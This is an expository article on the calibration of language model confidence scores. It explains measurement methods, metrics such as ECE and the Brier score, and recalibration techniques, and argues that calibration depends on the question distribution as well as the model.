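# Calibration as a joint property of model and task

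## Confidence, calibration and how they are measured

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster gives match how often the forecasts come true. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the service is calibrated at that level. The same standard applies to any system that attaches a probability to each of its answers, which a language model (a program trained to predict text, like those behind chatbots) can do.

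If a model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct, a hospital or a law firm can act on answers above some probability threshold and send the rest to a person. But calibration always depends on the set of questions, so a model that is calibrated on a benchmark, a fixed test with known answers, can be miscalibrated in use.

### Where a confidence score comes from

Confidence here means the probability, from 0 to 1, that a model or a separate scorer attached to it assigns to an answer being correct. A language model has several such probabilities, and they can differ a lot for the same answer.

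One source of confidence scores is the probability a language model assigns to its own answer. The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each next token given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. The product is tiny for long answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. Both measure how likely the wording is, which is not quite how likely the answer is to be true. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) notes this problem and reports good calibration in large models when the question listed lettered options, so that each answer was a single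 letter.

A second way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. This works through any text interface. With the chatbots of that year, the stated probabilities were typically better calibrated than those estimated from repeated sampling. Models can also answer in phrases such as "highly likely", but researchers then have to assign each phrase a probability. Tian and colleagues based theirs on a survey of 123 people, while *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) spaces the phrases from "very low" to "very high" at equal intervals.

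Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which measures a model's confidence in its own answer. The model first answers a question, then receives a second prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and the options (A) True and (B) False. The probability it gives to "(A)" is the confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, the values were close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples helped, as did showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question.

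The last common source is agreement among repeated samples, or self-consistency. The evaluator draws K more answers to the same question and calculates the share of all K + 1 answers that match the main one. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses a second model to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Agreement shows how strongly the model favours an answer. As *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes explicitly, it tracks correctness but is not a probability of being correct. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that the majority answer of OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 was wrong in 48% of the cases where at least 80% of samples agreed.

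Each family has many variants. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) implements 27 methods. Ten use token probabilities, 13 use agreement, and four, including P(True), ask the model.

### The definition, and a worked example

Let X be a question, f(X) the confidence in the model's answer to it, and Y the outcome: 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not. The model is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X) = v] = v, for every value v that the confidence takes.

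A model is calibrated if, among its answers with confidence v, a share v is correct. This share is an expectation over a distribution of questions, a fact the notation makes easy to miss. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) states an equivalent condition and points out that no finite test can check it exactly when confidence varies continuously, because hardly any two answers have the same confidence. Evaluators therefore group answers into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin.

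Take an invented model that answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and whose confidence takes three values:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 9.125 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 6.375 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 5.150 |

A reliability diagram plots these rows as points, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right represents perfect calibration. All three points lie below it, so this model is overconfident; points above it would mean underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, and here half of the answers belong to the worst-calibrated point.

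Expected calibration error (ECE) puts those weights back. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − confidence|

For the table, this is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.11, so confidence differs from accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. The figure depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and it also varies by chance when the bins contain few answers.

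The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is computed without bins. It is the mean of (confidence − outcome)² over all answers, and lower is better. In the top row, 40 correct answers contribute 0.05² each and 10 wrong ones contribute 0.95² each, for a total of 9.125. The three rows add up to 20.65, so the Brier score is 0.2065. A constant confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

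On its own 0.2065 is hard to read, but it splits into parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through the algebra. In a bin with confidence p and accuracy q, the mean squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging over bins, and writing ȳ for overall accuracy, gives

Brier = Σw(p − q)² − Σw(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

where w is each bin's share of the answers. The first term, reliability, is the penalty for miscalibration. The second, resolution, is the credit for sorting answers into bins whose accuracies really differ. The third depends only on how often the model is right. For the table the sum is 0.014 − 0.0175 + 0.21 = 0.2065.

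### Calibration is not discrimination

A second model could also get 70 of the 100 questions right but attach a confidence of 0.7 to every answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses this case. The model is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones, because any threshold keeps all of its answers or none of them.

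The constant model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant model scores 0.5, which is chance, and the model in the table scores about 0.65. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence in the table would leave AUROC unchanged but make calibration much worse.

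The Brier score mixes the two properties. The constant model has a better ECE than the overconfident model but a slightly worse Brier score, 0.21 compared with 0.2065. *Probability calibration*, in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, warns for this reason that a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration. However, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy on a test can bring ECE close to zero by reporting that accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

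Both scores also change when only accuracy changes, which makes comparisons between models easy to misread. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider models that always give the same confidence q. If accuracy is a, ECE is |a − q| and the Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). If two models always give 0.9, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10 and their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.17. Across 40 comparisons of real models, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE. By the definition above, the more accurate model is closer to calibrated on those questions, but it doesn't follow that its confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

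### Four ways to correct confidence

The gaps in the table look easy to repair by replacing 0.95 with 0.80, and so on. Recalibration does this systematically by fitting a function from raw confidence to corrected confidence on labelled examples, which here are answers that somebody has checked for correctness. The model does not change. Guo and colleagues compared the main methods on image and text classifiers, assuming that the labelled examples and the later test data come from the same distribution.

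Histogram binning is the crudest method. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and assigns every answer in a bin the share of labelled examples there that were correct. Applied to the table, it returns 0.80, 0.70 and 0.45. ECE on those same 100 answers falls to zero, though it would not on new ones, and the Brier score falls by exactly the reliability term, to 0.1925. The method cannot distinguish between answers in the same bin. It also needs many labelled examples. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that the number required grows in proportion to the number of bins.

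Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data. It fits the non-decreasing step function g that minimises the sum of (g(c) − Y)² over the labelled examples, where c is the raw confidence. On the table it gives the same result as histogram binning, because accuracy already rises with confidence. If the middle row had been right 27 times out of 30, accuracy would have dropped from 0.90 in that row to 0.80 in the top one, and isotonic regression would have merged the two at 67/80, or about 0.84. No threshold could then separate them. Isotonic regression can turn a wrong ranking into a tie but cannot reverse it.

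Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, writes it for a single confidence number as

g(c) = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is its inverse. Two parameters need few labels, but they allow only one family of shapes. With a = 0.58 and b = −0.32 the curve takes 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.55 to 0.45, as it should, and takes 0.75 to 0.58 when the right value is 0.70.

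Temperature scaling drops the shift b and keeps one parameter, the temperature T:

g(c) = σ(logit(c) / T)

A T above 1 pulls confidence towards one half. With T = 2, the three levels in the table become 0.81, 0.63 and 0.53, and ECE falls from 0.11 to about 0.04, a large gain from changing one parameter. Guo and colleagues got similar results with real networks. On one image classifier, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

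Temperature scaling cannot fully correct the bottom row, where accuracy is 0.45, because no temperature can move a confidence of 0.55 below one half. Shen shows more generally that if every raw confidence exceeds one half and accuracy is below one half, ECE stays above one half minus the accuracy, whatever the temperature. This bound applies to a single confidence number. When the model supplies probabilities for all K options, temperature scaling raises each to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one, so the top option's probability can fall as far as 1/K. In both cases the chosen answer stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that guarantees this. They also note that the method fails when the labelled examples contain no errors, because the best-fitting temperature is then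 zero, which pushes every confidence to 1. This can easily happen with a small sample from an accurate model.

No one can fully check a model's calibration after Platt or temperature scaling, because these methods produce continuous outputs. When those outputs are grouped into bins to measure the error, overconfidence at one end of a bin can cancel underconfidence at the other. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier and measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

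None of the four methods can add information, because each uses only the raw confidence as input. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, one with a 90% chance of a positive outcome and one with 10%. A constant score of 0.5 is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Of that, 0.09 comes from randomness that no forecaster could remove, and 0.16 comes from giving both kinds the same score. Recalibration reduces only the part that comes from miscalibration, which is already zero. Removing the 0.16 requires a different score that distinguishes the two kinds. For the same reason, any strictly increasing correction, including temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive a, leaves AUROC unchanged.

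### What counts as the task

The task is everything outside the model, which we have so far called "the questions". It includes the distribution of questions, the prompt, the tools the model may use, and the rule that decides what counts as correct. Changing any of these can change the confidence, the outcome Y, or both.

A model's measured confidence can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer and its grade fixed and varied only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Mean confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt.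 AUROC also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt changed how the answers ranked by confidence as well as the overall level. Any description of these models as overconfident or underconfident should therefore name the prompt.

Tools change both a model's accuracy and its confidence. A model with a search engine gets different questions right. The evidence on confidence is less direct. Kadavath and colleagues trained a scorer to predict the probability that a model would answer a question correctly, and that probability rose when the prompt included a relevant source document.

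The grading rule affects only Y. Suppose a stricter grader accepts "Washington" but not the longer phrase, and rejects 10 of the 40 correct answers in the table's top row for reasons like this. Accuracy in that row drops to 0.60 and ECE rises from 0.11 to 0.21, although the model and its answers are the same. Tian and colleagues found exact matching too harsh and had another language model judge whether an answer was equivalent to the reference, which makes that judge's mistakes part of the task too.

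### Why benchmarks seldom report calibration

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC require only a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that most current benchmarks already provide both, so developers could start reporting calibration now. They looked at public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine report results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report included it, but later releases did not. They describe their review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. They attribute the omission more to convention than to difficulty, and propose that leaderboards add a calibration column and that reviewers treat missing calibration results as a methodological flaw. They exempt open-ended writing, where many different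 answers are acceptable and neither confidence nor correctness has a settled definition.

The argument is convincing for multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding tests, but these benchmarks supply only the grades. The confidence comes from the model under a particular prompt, and Kim and Kang's results show how much the choice of prompt can change it. A leaderboard column of ECE figures alone would therefore mix different measuring procedures and, by Yang and colleagues' argument, partly repeat the accuracy column. Publishing each answer's confidence and grade, along with the exact prompt, would take little more work and would let others compute whichever measure they need.

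## Why calibration depends on the questions as well as the model

A record of a model's confidence scores and grades on a benchmark describes the model on that benchmark's questions. The argument that it may not describe the model anywhere else is short:

1. The model's accuracy at confidence v is an average over questions, so it depends on how common each question is.
2. Questions that get the same confidence usually differ in how likely the model is to answer them correctly.
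3. Users ask questions in different proportions from a benchmark.
4. Accuracy at confidence v can therefore change in use, even if the model and all its confidence scores stay the same.

Step 1 is arithmetic, and few people would dispute step 3. Step 2 is easier to dispute, because a good enough model might give two questions the same confidence only if it is equally likely to get both right.

The claim "this model is calibrated" is incomplete until the speaker names a distribution of questions. Formal definitions include the distribution. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) defines a forecaster as well calibrated "with respect to a distribution". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes that its definition depends crucially on the distribution, which it takes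 to be whichever question set is being tested.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and the density ratio

Let P be the distribution of questions used to check or correct a model's confidence, and let Q be the deployment distribution, the distribution of questions the model receives in use. Let η(x) = E[Y | X = x] be the probability that the model's answer to question x is correct.

In covariate shift, the mix of questions changes while η stays the same. This happens if a developer calibrates a model on a broad set of exam questions and then sells it to a law firm. In concept shift, η changes, so the same question has a different chance of a correct answer. This can happen when a legislature amends a statute or a grader applies a stricter rule.

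Researchers have not always used these names consistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected published definitions of covariate shift and found one in which η changes, although the term usually means that η stays fixed. They reserve "concept shift" for cases where the mix of questions stays fixed. Deployment can easily change both η and the mix of questions, a combination they considered impossible to solve at the time.

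If X includes the prompt and tools as well as the question, this scheme also covers new prompts and new tools. A prompt that nobody used during calibration is then an input that P does not contain.

The density ratio w(x) = Q(x) / P(x) is how much more common a question is in deployment than in the calibration data, so a question with w = 3 is three times as common in deployment. The ratio is meaningful only if Q contains nothing that is absent from P, since otherwise it divides by zero. If a calibration set has no questions about Portuguese tax, reweighting it cannot show how often the model answers such questions correctly. Park and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that w never exceeds some bound U. These are strong assumptions for a chatbot, because its users can type anything.

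### How far accuracy moves away from confidence

Suppose a model is calibrated on P and then deployed on Q, which differs from P by a covariate shift and contains only inputs that also occur in P. Its accuracy at confidence v under Q can be derived from its accuracy under P in three steps.

An average under Q is the same as an average under P in which each question counts w times. Among the answers with confidence v, this gives

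E_Q[Y | f = v] = E_P[wY | f = v] / E_P[w | f = v]

The denominator is needed because answers at this confidence may become more or less common as a whole. Now subtract v from both sides. Since the model is calibrated on P, v equals E_P[Y | f = v], so

E_Q[Y | f = v] − v = (E_P[wY | f = v] − E_P[w | f = v] · E_P[Y | f = v]) / E_P[w | f = v]

The numerator is the definition of a covariance. At confidence v, therefore,

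accuracy − confidence = Cov_P(w, Y | f = v) / E_P[w | f = v]

A calibrated model stays calibrated under a covariate shift only if, at each confidence level, the questions that become more common are on average as hard for the model as the rest. If they are harder, the model becomes overconfident at that level, and if they are easier, it becomes underconfident.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent condition, E_P[(Y − f)h | f] = 0, where the function h weights the questions. With h = w and f = v, the left side becomes E_P[wY | f = v] − v · E_P[w | f = v], which is the same covariance.

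Harder questions alone don't break calibration. Suppose deployment doubles the share of questions that get a confidence of 0.55 but leaves the mix of questions within each confidence level unchanged. The model's overall accuracy falls, but w is constant within each level, so the covariance is zero and the model is still calibrated.

The formula also contains no sample size, so a million more labelled examples from P would let us measure accuracy under P very precisely but leave the gap under Q as large as before. Survey researchers know this problem well. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an identity for the difference between a dataset's average and the population's. That difference also depends on how inclusion in the data correlates with the quantity of interest.

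### A worked example: algebra and law

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to its answers on a set of questions, half algebra and half law. It gets 95% of the algebra right and 65% of the law. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so it is calibrated at this level. In deployment, 10% of the questions at this level are algebra and 90% are law. If its accuracy on each subject stays the same, it is now right only 68% of the time, so it is overconfident.

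| Topic | Share under P | Share under Q | w | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Law | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.65 |

The ratios in the table assume that the level as a whole is as common as before, so that E_P[w | f = 0.80] = 1. If it became twice as common, both ratios would double and the division would cancel the change. The covariance is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.65 − 1 × 0.80 = 0.68 − 0.80 = −0.12

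Accuracy falls to 68%, and the model is overconfident by 12 percentage points. Its chance of answering each question correctly has not changed, and neither has any confidence score.

The size of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation is 0.8 for w and 0.15 for accuracy by topic, and their product is 0.12, so this shift produces the largest gap possible for its size. The gap stays small if the mix changes only a little, or if the questions within a level are nearly alike in accuracy. A model that gave algebra questions 0.95 confidence and law questions 0.65 would stay calibrated under this shift. This is the idea behind multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups at once.

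A developer who knows the new mix can correct for it. Weighting each labelled algebra answer by 0.2 and each law answer by 1.8, then recalibrating, changes 0.80 to 0.68. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, prove that weighting by w gives the right objective for any recalibration method that minimises an average loss. The weighting requires questions from deployment, but no grades. Park and colleagues estimate w by training a classifier to tell which distribution a question came from. With equal numbers from each, the ideal classifier gives a question the probability 1 / (1 + w) of coming from P, so w can be calculated from its output. But the estimate can be poor when the distributions are very different. Park and colleagues' bound on calibration error multiplies the classifier's excess error by (1 + U)⁴, which is 10,000 if some questions are nine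 times as common in deployment. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) likewise proves its guarantees under covariate shift only when the ratio is known or can be estimated well from the data.

The corrected score still depends on the distribution of questions. On the original exam questions the model would now give 0.68 where it is right 80% of the time, so it would be underconfident by 12 points. Pampari and Ermon show the same effect in a simulation. After recalibration on the source data, 70% to 80% of cases with a score between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, as calibration requires, but on the shifted data nearly all cases in that range were positive. Correcting on the source data could even leave the scores on the shifted data worse than no correction. In measurements on language models, *Zuse* (2026) reports that the best temperature would range from about 0.25 to 2.5 across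 its sources of questions. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) likewise treats a fitted correction as a property of the data it was fitted to.

### Would a good enough model be calibrated everywhere?

The example works because the model gives algebra and law the same confidence. A better model might distinguish between them and account for every other difference that matters. Pampari and Ermon say that a model able to learn the true relationship would be calibrated on both source and target.

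If a model's confidence f(x) equals the chance η(x) of a correct answer for every question x, the model stays calibrated under covariate shift. All the questions at confidence v then have the same chance v of a correct answer, so changing their mix can't alter the accuracy at that level.

Only the predictor f(x) = E[Y | x] is calibrated on every distribution of questions. Suppose a model f is calibrated on every distribution. One such distribution contains a single question x. The only confidence that occurs there is f(x), and the accuracy at that confidence is E[Y | x], so calibration requires f(x) = E[Y | x]. The same argument applies to every question.

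A model is calibrated on each individual question only if its confidence equals η(x), the probability that its answer to question x is graded correct. If the model always gives the same answer to a question, and the grader always gives that answer the same grade, then η(x) is either 0 or 1. The confidence must then be 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. Such a model could still answer many questions badly, but its confidence would always match whether its answer was correct. Calibration over a group of questions is a much weaker requirement. A model that gives a confidence of 0.7 to ten answers, seven of them correct, is calibrated on the ten together but not on any single answer.

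If a model samples its answers randomly and gets a question right in 70% of attempts, then 0.7 is the right confidence for that question. However, most confidence scores are for a particular answer. Once the question and the answer are both fixed, whether the answer is marked correct can vary only if the grading is inconsistent.

Calibration on every distribution is arguably more than anyone needs, because no real deployment consists of one question. A developer might settle for calibration on a limited family of deployments. This is possible in principle, and it requires the covariance to vanish only for the density ratios in that family. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives such a guarantee for density ratios that a chosen class of functions can approximate. This is still a stronger requirement than calibration on one distribution, and *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*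 (2021) describes calibration in several domains at once as a form of invariance.

Higher accuracy also helps, but less than one might hope. Suppose the mix of questions shifts so that some make up as much as ten times their former share of the questions at a given confidence level. The error rate at that level can then rise tenfold, so accuracy at a confidence of 0.99 could fall to 0.90. Whether that drop matters depends on how people use those answers.

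Concept shift defeats even the predictor that equals η. If η changes from η_P to η_Q and the confidence scores stay the same, the gap at each level gains a second term:

accuracy − confidence = Cov_P(w, Y | f = v) / E_P[w | f = v] + E_Q[η_Q − η_P | f = v]

A predictor that is perfect on P makes the first term zero but doesn't change the second. According to Wu and colleagues, the basic difficulty is that no single predictor is best under every version of η. When a statute is amended, adding the date to the input would technically turn the change into covariate shift, but the new inputs would have dates that appear in no past data.

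### Why training favours calibration on the training distribution

Language models learn to predict text by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Like the Brier score, cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so one might reasonably hope that enough training on it makes a model calibrated in general.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, consider strictly proper scoring rules, for which the true probability is the only forecast with the best expected score. They prove that under any such rule, a predictor is calibrated on a distribution D (its accuracy equals its confidence at every level) if and only if no adjustment based on its confidence alone would improve its expected score on D. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence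 is 0.70, replacing 0.70 with 0.60 improves its expected score.

Both sides of this equivalence refer to the same D. In the algebra and law example, no function of the confidence alone can improve the Brier score under P. Under Q, changing 0.80 to 0.68 improves the score at that confidence level by 0.12², or 0.0144. Training on P does not reward that change.

It does provide an incentive to separate the two topics, because doing so would improve the Brier score under P by 0.15², or 0.0225. This is the best argument for expecting larger models to generalise, since they can represent finer distinctions. But the incentive depends on how common each topic is in training. If law made up only 1% of the questions at this level, the model's calibrated confidence would be 0.947, and separating law from algebra would improve the score by less than 0.001. A law firm would then get answers with a confidence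 of 0.947 that are right only 65% of the time. Training therefore provides the least incentive to separate rare topics, where a shift can do the most harm.

Nakkiran and colleagues use the same connection to explain why base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, are often calibrated on question sets without having been trained for it. They conjecture that pretraining leaves no easy improvements to be made. They note that the theory strictly requires this to hold on each evaluation set separately. They assume that it does, which they find plausible if each set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining data. The 1% calculation suggests why the size of that part matters.

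The experiments covered models of many sizes on four question sets. Only base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were reliably calibrated. Models trained further as assistants were not, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first. The theory does not predict calibration in either case, so it gives little reason to expect good calibration from most of the models people use.

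Optimizing a proper scoring rule does not guarantee calibration, even on the training distribution, if the model is too simple. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input variable. Half the cases have negative labels, with inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half have positive labels, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive label jumps from 0 to 0.5 at −1, and from 0.5 to 1 at 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve to these steps, and the best-scoring curve is badly miscalibrated. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but score worse.

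### Reference classes and Dawid's forecaster

Philosophers have long discussed a version of this difficulty, called the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a standard case about a rodeo where 99% of the crowd got in without paying, but only 10% of former boy scouts and a third of Canadians did so. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout. Each class gives a different probability that he did not pay, and nobody has data on other Canadian former scouts.

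A law question with a confidence of 0.80 belongs both to the class of all questions at that level, which the model gets right 80% of the time, and to the class of law questions at that level, which it gets right 65% of the time. Both frequencies are correct, but a law firm should use the second because its questions are law questions. It could use a narrower class, such as maritime law questions, but narrower classes have fewer examples, and a single question has no frequency to measure. So even if a model's confidence f(x) equaled the true probability η(x) of a correct answer for every question x, no finite dataset could confirm it.

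Roth and Tolbert argue that disagreement between models is less of a problem when the models make many predictions. Suppose two models often disagree, and on the questions where the first gives the higher probability, it averages 0.80 and the second averages 0.60. Whatever the accuracy on those questions, at least one model is wrong by 10 points or more, and enough labelled examples will show which. This limits how far two well-tested models can disagree overall, but it does not determine the probability for any single case.

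In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician A. P. Dawid (1982) proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being well calibrated. Each day, the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing all past outcomes. Someone else selects days for a test, using any rule that decides on each day before its weather is known. The forecaster must assign probability one to the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on the selected days shrinking to zero as the number of those days grows without limit.

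The theorem covers every such selection, so it is much stronger than a result about calibration on all days together. But a forecaster can be certain of being calibrated and still be wrong. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane points out that someone who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and of none on even-numbered days is coherent. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under further conditions. A language model working through a benchmark normally gets no feedback between questions.

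Dawid also shows that a forecaster can be calibrated over all days but miscalibrated on some of them. His example is a forecaster who treats days as independent and, after r rainy days out of n, gives (r + 1) / (n + 2) as the probability of rain. Suppose it rains on 70% of days after a rainy day and 30% of days after a dry one, so that half of all days are rainy. The forecasts settle at 0.5 and are calibrated over all days, but it rains on 70% of the days that follow rain. In the formula, selecting only those days sets w to 2 after rainy days and 0 after dry ones, which gives a covariance of 0.2. Dawid adds that recalibrating a forecaster on one record does not ensure agreement on other selections.

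Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no coherent forecaster is immune to miscalibration by showing how to construct weather for which any given forecaster is miscalibrated. Whenever the forecast is at most 0.5, the true chance of rain is the forecast plus 0.5, and whenever it is higher, the true chance is one minus the forecast. A forecast of 0.3 is then followed by rain 80% of the time, and a forecast of 0.8 only 20% of the time.

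## How the selection of questions creates over- and underconfidence

Oakes constructed a sequence of weather to defeat a particular forecaster. People who write tests do a milder version of this when they pick questions they expect many people to get wrong. Someone who is well calibrated on ordinary questions will then look overconfident on the test.

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments in which people typically choose between two answers, for example whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and state a confidence between 50% and 100%. The researchers then subtract accuracy from mean confidence over the whole set of questions, and a positive difference means overconfidence. People tend to be overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Language models show it too.

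### Two explanations of the hard-easy effect

One explanation is that researchers use unrepresentative questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, propose that people answer from cues whose reliability they have learned through experience. A West German judging which of two cities is larger might consider whether only one of them has a football team in the top division. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. Someone who has learned this will be about 91% confident, and calibrated on pairs drawn at random. But if a quiz writer prefers pairs in which the smaller city has the team, the same person becomes overconfident. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone gets this wrong, so a quiz writer is more likely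 to choose it than the same question about Berlin and Rome.

The other explanation is regression to the mean. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it will fall too little when questions get harder and rise too little when they get easier. Suppose that mean confidence c on a set of questions depends on accuracy a as

c = m + b(a − m)

where m is the accuracy at which the two agree and b, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly confidence responds to difficulty. Then

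overconfidence = c − a = (1 − b)(m − a)

Confidence minus accuracy is positive on sets harder than m and negative on easier ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, consider this the simplest explanation because it doesn't assume any wish to appear knowledgeable.

The algebra and law example is the extreme case, with b = 0. That model is calibrated at a confidence of 0.80, yet it is 15 points underconfident on algebra and 15 points overconfident on law. So even a perfectly calibrated model shows a hard-easy effect if researchers group questions by a difference in difficulty that its confidence doesn't reflect.

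Both explanations predict overconfidence on questions that someone picked because people get them wrong. Their predictions differ on questions that are hard but fairly sampled. If selection is the whole explanation, people should be calibrated on these, because they have learned that their cues are weak in that domain. If regression is the explanation, their confidence should still be too high.

### The German cities experiment

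Gigerenzer and colleagues tested the selection account on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. They randomly sampled 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked the students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The researchers repeated the comparison in a second experiment with 97 new students and 210 pairs from a new sample of cities.

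| Experiment | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected general knowledge | 52.9% | 66.7% |
| 1 | Representative city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| 2 | Selected general knowledge | 56.2% | 71.6% |
| 2 | Representative city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% |

In the first experiment, overconfidence was about 14 points on the selected questions and disappeared on the representative ones. In the second, it was about 15 points on the selected questions and 3 on the representative ones. Neither warning students about overconfidence nor offering a prize for the best performance reduced it.

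Average confidence can equal overall accuracy even when people are poorly calibrated, because overconfidence at some confidence levels can cancel underconfidence at others. In the first experiment, students were underconfident on city pairs when their confidence was low and overconfident when it was high. When they were 100% confident, they were right 90.8% of the time.

The two sets also differ in subject matter. To check whether this explained the result, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge questions in difficulty, measured by how many students got each one right. Accuracy on this matched set was therefore about 53%, and its calibration curve showed the same overconfidence as the selected set. This rules out subject matter as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether selection or difficulty is responsible. The matched questions are harder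 than the other city questions, and they are also unrepresentative because the researchers chose them by how often students had missed them. Selecting the more frequently missed questions from a calibrated set always produces overconfidence.

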